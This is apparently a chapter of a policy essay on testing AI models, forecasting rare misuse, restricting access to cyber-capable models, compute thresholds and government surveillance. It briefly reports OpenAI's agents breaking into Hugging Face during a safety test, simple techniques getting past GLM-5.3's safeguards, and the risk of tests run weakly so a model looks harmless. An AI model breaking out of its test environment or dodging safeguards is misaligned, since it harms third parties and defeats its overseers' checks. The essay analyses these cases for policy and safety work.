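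Writing a hard enough test can cost much more than running it. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would need serious flaws that nobody has published. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have little power to demand better conditions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said "you have to stay on their good side".

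Large tests can be dangerous too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A longer test gives a capable agent more chances to do something like this, so testers need not only a larger budget but also stronger barriers around the agent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a badly behaved model could already do harm at that stage. Testing then would also give them more time.

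### Forecasting from a small test

Predicting the results of a large test from a small one would save testers much of the cost and delay. The simplest method is to extend the curve of scores, but the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1 in 2 chance of solving any of 90 tasks, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving any of ten harder ones. After ten attempts at each task, its score is about 90% and seems to have levelled off, but after 10,000 attempts at each it has solved all 100.

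*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts from how difficulty varies across problems, as Schaeffer and colleagues do. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and finds the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures.

They also concentrate the attempts on the hardest tasks, because whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to the forecast. In the example above, ten attempts at each task would have only about a 10% chance of producing any success on the hard ones. If the testers instead dropped each task after its first success, they could spend about 820 of the same 1,000 attempts on the hard tasks, raising the chance to 56%.

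Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem and found them at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tried. But the method assumes that each attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success, which isn't true of an agent that learns from its failures. It also assumes that no task is impossible.

For some dangerous answers, testers can measure a very small probability without generating thousands of replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and testers can use these probabilities to calculate how likely it is to give a specific harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used the ten requests most likely to succeed to predict how likely the best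 request in a much larger set would be to succeed.

Suppose the best of 100 requests works with probability 0.01%, or 10^−4, and the best of 1,000 with probability 1%, or 10^−2. Increasing the number of requests tenfold halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the best of 10,000 requests will work 10% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 32% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts for the single most effective request were less reliable. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more. These forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues used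 models from 2024 and assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but a determined misuser would change tactics after each refusal.

A tenfold error is large when a company is deciding whether to release a model, but it is much better than treating 900 failures as proof of safety. There is less evidence that such forecasts work for agents on long tasks. AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict how much safety margin its tests left for more powerful models.

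Recording partial progress should help testers see whether a larger budget makes a difference. Suppose an agent reaches step 10 of a 32-step attack with 10 million tokens and step 16 with 50 million. It scores zero both times if testers record only completed attacks, but recording each step shows that it got further with the larger budget.

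## Rules for abilities once limited by human effort

Few laws forbid people to read everything a stranger has posted in public, send tailored applications to 500 funds, or search a published program for flaws. Lawmakers had little reason to write such laws, because doing these things on a large scale took more work than almost anyone could manage. AI removes most of that work, but the acts are still legal.

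Governments and institutions can respond in roughly six ways. They can build barriers that extra effort doesn't overcome, limit or charge for volume, ask people to identify themselves, restrict access to the most capable models, regulate large-scale use of computing, or change the law on the act itself. All of these burden some innocent people, and people can find ways around all of them.

### Barriers, limits and identity checks

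A hard barrier works best when legitimate users have something that intruders lack. A login that also requires a code from the user's phone stops a program that can guess passwords all night. Anthropic recommended such logins to defenders in May 2026 because they help even when a patch is late. The requirement burdens people who lose their phones, and an attacker may still trick someone into handing over the code.

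Courts and funds can't use a barrier like this because they have to accept documents from strangers, and a hopeless application can look just like a good one until somebody reads it. For privacy, the nearest equivalent is to delete records, since an agent can't combine records that nobody kept. But copies often survive, and honest researchers lose the data too.

Limits on how much each user can submit, such as arXiv's cap, work when a few people submit most of the material, but do little when thousands of newcomers submit one item each. Heavy users can also get around these limits by splitting their submissions among colleagues or accounts.

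A fee discourages mass submissions without capping their number, but a flat fee also deters a volunteer who has found one serious software flaw. A refundable deposit deters bad reports more than good ones. Suppose maintainers take a $20 deposit with each bug report and keep it only if the report is worthless. Someone whose reports are worthless 95% of the time loses an average of $19 per report, while someone whose reports are worthless 10% of the time loses $2. If reviewers are paid $120 an hour, each lost deposit covers ten minutes of reading. But someone still has to read the reports, and people without $20 to spare can't submit any.

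Limits and deposits work only if an institution can tell people apart, so they tend to lead to identity checks. These checks also make it harder for banned people to return. But they exclude people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a flaw in their employer's software, and a determined person can borrow or buy another identity.

Identity rules can also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer, presumably because the company couldn't tell which customers were foreign. In its guide to the order,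 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July with extra safeguards, and some then complained that it refused basic biology questions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out how.

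### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried restricting access voluntarily. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It had no plans at that stage to make Mythos Preview generally available.

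On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. It forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also acknowledged that Anthropic did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, ending a full restriction on such models that had lasted nine weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company calling its safeguards "robust enough". They pass suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic may have finished the work that week, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging either statement.

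The lead over other companies was at least as short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Mythos Preview, did about as well in AISI's attack tests. By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The lead over open-weight models lasted longer. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and released the weights after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that the models the company had warned about "have now arrived". It reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. But anyone who downloads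 a model can modify it, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

Defenders therefore had about 20 weeks before a roughly comparable model became available to anyone with the hardware. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and organisations typically took another 43 days to install the patch, so maintainers needed to hear about a flaw by the start of July for a typical machine to be safe by the end of August. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 75. Partners who could repair their own code gained much more from the head start than those who relied on volunteers.

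### Was the restriction worth it?

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos described an optimistic case in which AI is one step past human ability and faces "a huge but finite pool of flaws". A head start would then have lasting value, because defenders could find and fix most of the flaws once. If every stronger model instead finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a new head start with each release.

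Some critics thought the restriction hurt defenders rather than attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that defenders were going without the best model just as attackers got open-weight agents that nobody could monitor or switch off. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this. Axios reports that American models' safeguards blocked requests for help investigating it, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. In October Anthropic expanded a three-tier programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

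Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the restriction had prevented much harm. In early October he argued that if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break. "Black October", a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To use a Firefox flaw, for example, an attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website.

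Defenders did have a head start in the period Lambert's evidence covers. GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs, so the limited damage in its first month is weak evidence of what an open-weight Mythos Preview would have done in April. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and Glasswing produced too few fixes to settle the question.

### How long any restriction can last

A company can restrict only its own models, so a restriction loses much of its effect once somebody else releases a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long that takes. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same overall score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

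The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average over several months is therefore a better guide for policy than the lag on one date. In May, Epoch AI put the overall average since January at four months.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its October estimate on an index in which GLM-5.3 scores 160. Mantell and Stewart list GPT-5.5 at 162, Mythos Preview at 165 and the best closed models at 171, so GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. They warn, however, that some scores come from only a few tests. Earlier in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.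 The two recent ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show which way the gap is moving.

All these estimates start from the day a closed model became public. Companies may have had equally good models in private for longer, which would give them and their partners more time than estimated. Even so, a plan that depends on restricted access needs to achieve its purpose within about half a year. That is long enough for a company to search its own software for flaws and fix them, but far too short for most legislatures to pass a law.

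### Thresholds based on training

Governments have also tried to single out powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 and adds a revenue test. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on a small number of models.

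Toby Ord argued in February 2025 that inference compute could defeat this approach. A model that gets more computation for each task can perform like one with more training. His essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a rule of thumb, with both quantities counted in powers of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference, its effective training is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations, so it performs almost like a model trained with 10^27. By the same rule, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

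Counting inference compute toward the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. Ord points out that the thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, whereas this would regulate dangerous uses. Regulators could instead set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He notes that this would complicate the rules and, since so many new models now reason at length, might simply lower the threshold for most developers.

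Ord (2025) returned to the argument in October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, and softened it. He had described extra inference as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but now said it would "complicate" that strategy. He gave several reasons to keep the thresholds: models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, the most capable models will probably still be the ones that use the most computation overall, and the gains from inference often level off.

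Ord also qualified what he had written about open-weight and stolen models. Getting the weights for free is worth less if most of the cost lies in running a model, but he now says only "somewhat" less, because someone who needs help with just a few tasks, such as making a chemical weapon, can afford a lot of inference on each. This is already true of cyberattacks. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using patches that hadn't yet reached users.

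Ord's argument is strongest where danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If a model trained with 10^24 operations can carry out a serious attack after a day of inference, the attack does the same harm even if a larger model would have needed only an hour. But the 0.7 in the formula is an average, and tasks differ a great deal. In AISI's tests, larger budgets greatly improved results in cybersecurity and mathematics but barely changed them in medical conversations. A regulator who applied the formula to every danger would overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

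A training threshold still makes sense as a first filter, because regulators can apply it before anyone has tested the model, but it shouldn't be the only one. Ord suggests testing what models can do with large inference budgets, and the EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. More tests would add costs for developers just below the threshold, and an unscrupulous developer could run the tests badly to make its model look weak.

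### Compute spent inside the laboratory

A company can also use inference compute to train its next model. It might have a model reason at length about thousands of problems, keep the good answers, and train a new model to produce them quickly. It can then repeat the process with the new model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network that suggested Go moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made its play stronger but slower. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the process. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its estimated rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were then rated in the low 3,000s, so the network had learned enough from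 the search to play at a professional level without it.

Ord thinks that a similar loop could make language models improve very quickly, but the October version adds that no laboratory had yet been seen to make it work, which "should give pause". Many tasks have no reliable way to check the result, as Go does with its clear winner, so the loop might work in mathematics and programming but stall elsewhere.

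Computation used this way counts towards the EU threshold. But oversight applies only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could keep improving a model in private without outsiders knowing how capable it was. This has already happened. Mathematicians learned what OpenAI's internal models could do when the company announced that one of them, which the public could not use, had disproved the unit distance conjecture.

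Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He also sees a case for rules that apply to the company instead of to each model it sells. Either approach would mainly burden a few large developers, which would have to reveal some commercial secrets. A company could evade such rules by testing its internal models too lightly to learn anything it would have to report.

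### Watching for large-scale use

Regulators could look at how people use computing power as well as how companies train models. For example, a law could require cloud companies to identify any customer who runs thousands of AI agents at once. This might reveal a state's attack programme or a company secretly automating its research.

A threshold based on computing use would miss many smaller dangers. The Claude agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about $300,000 of output tokens, while an attack on Firefox cost $1,000. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also catch many ordinary customers, and the amount of computing used wouldn't distinguish them from the attacker.

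Large users could also split their work between several providers or buy their own chips. Training a large model benefits from having all the chips in one place, but inference can run in many data centres. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls on chips to become less effective as inference grows. These measures would still make very large secret projects harder, which may be enough to justify them.

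### Data that the government already holds

Until recently, a government that lawfully held records on millions of people could read only a small fraction of those records. Suppose an agency has files on a million citizens, and an analyst needs four hours to read each one. At $50 an hour, reading them all would cost $200 million and occupy about 2,000 analysts for a year. Lermen and colleagues' AI agents cost $1 to $4 per profile, and at that rate the job would cost $1 million to $4 million. A law that controls only how the agency collects records would not limit how many of them it reads.

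A dispute over this kind of analysis reached a US court in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted some military uses of Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that the department and other national security agencies use Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. But Anthropic's terms forbade "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

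In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused. In March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The judges applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The ruling doesn't settle how much analysis of Americans' data is lawful.

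That question matters more under a contract that allows "any lawful use", because the law is then the only limit. Amodei, quoted by Common Dreams, warned that AI-driven mass surveillance poses "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties". In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the surveillance researcher Guariglia says the government can already scrape the internet, use data from its own departments and buy more from data brokers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given existing legal restrictions. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits, but their dispute is weak evidence of any plan to spy on citizens.

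A supplier's terms are a poor substitute for law. The department can buy from a company with looser terms, or run an open-weight model that has none. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and the company can change its terms at any time.

A law could require a government agency to get a warrant before combining several databases into a profile of a named person, even if it obtained each database lawfully. Because the law would regulate the act of profiling, it would apply whichever AI model the agency used. Investigators would lose some time in ordinary cases. The law would also have to cover finished profiles bought from private firms, since an agency could otherwise use them to evade the rule. Independent inspectors would need access to records of each search, because people rarely find out that somebody has profiled them.

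### Who can afford the hardest problems

Early chatbots gave everyone the same quality of help for about a dollar a day. Ord compares them to Coca-Cola, which Andy Warhol said was the same for the president and the poorest person in America, since no amount of money buys a better one. Inference scaling ended this equality, because people with more money can now buy better answers. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

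Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $10 and succeeds once in 10,000 tries. A student with $1,000 has a 1% chance of solving it, and a company with $1 million is almost certain to. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the average cost of a solution drops from $100,000 to about $600 in two years. If they fall 3.4-fold a year, it is still more than $8,600 after two years.

Poorer users may therefore catch up on any particular problem, but a later solution is worth much less if the first one brought a patent, a prize or the use of a secret software flaw. The problems solved first will also tend to be those that interest the people with the most computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else.

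Restricted release adds a second kind of inequality. Anthropic's $100 million in free use would pay for about 5,000 searches like the one on OpenBSD, but the company chose who received it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it leaves schools and small firms dependent on others to find and repair the flaws in their software. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicted this temporary advantage for defenders with plenty of resources.

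Governments could narrow the gap by paying for searches that nobody else has a reason to fund, such as checking old libraries that thousands of small organisations use. They would also have to pay people to make the repairs.

### Where low barriers help

Some old barriers, such as long benefits forms and complicated court procedures, kept out people with good claims, and nobody should rebuild them. When AI helps these people, agencies and courts have more work, but much of it is the work they exist to do.

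Who bears the harm is a useful guide to how strict a rule should be. Unmasking an anonymous writer hurts someone who never agreed to it, so there is a good case for a strict rule. An extra application mostly takes up a reviewer's time, and the institution can pay for more reviewing, choose by lottery or limit repeat applicants. It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. An overwhelmed court or preprint server can tighten its rules the next month, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

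Suppose 1,000 more people apply for a benefit because AI helps them with the form, and 600 of them qualify. If each application takes half an hour to check, at $30 an hour, the extra work costs $15,000, or $25 for each person who gets the benefit. Making the form harder again would save that money by keeping 600 eligible people from getting the benefit.
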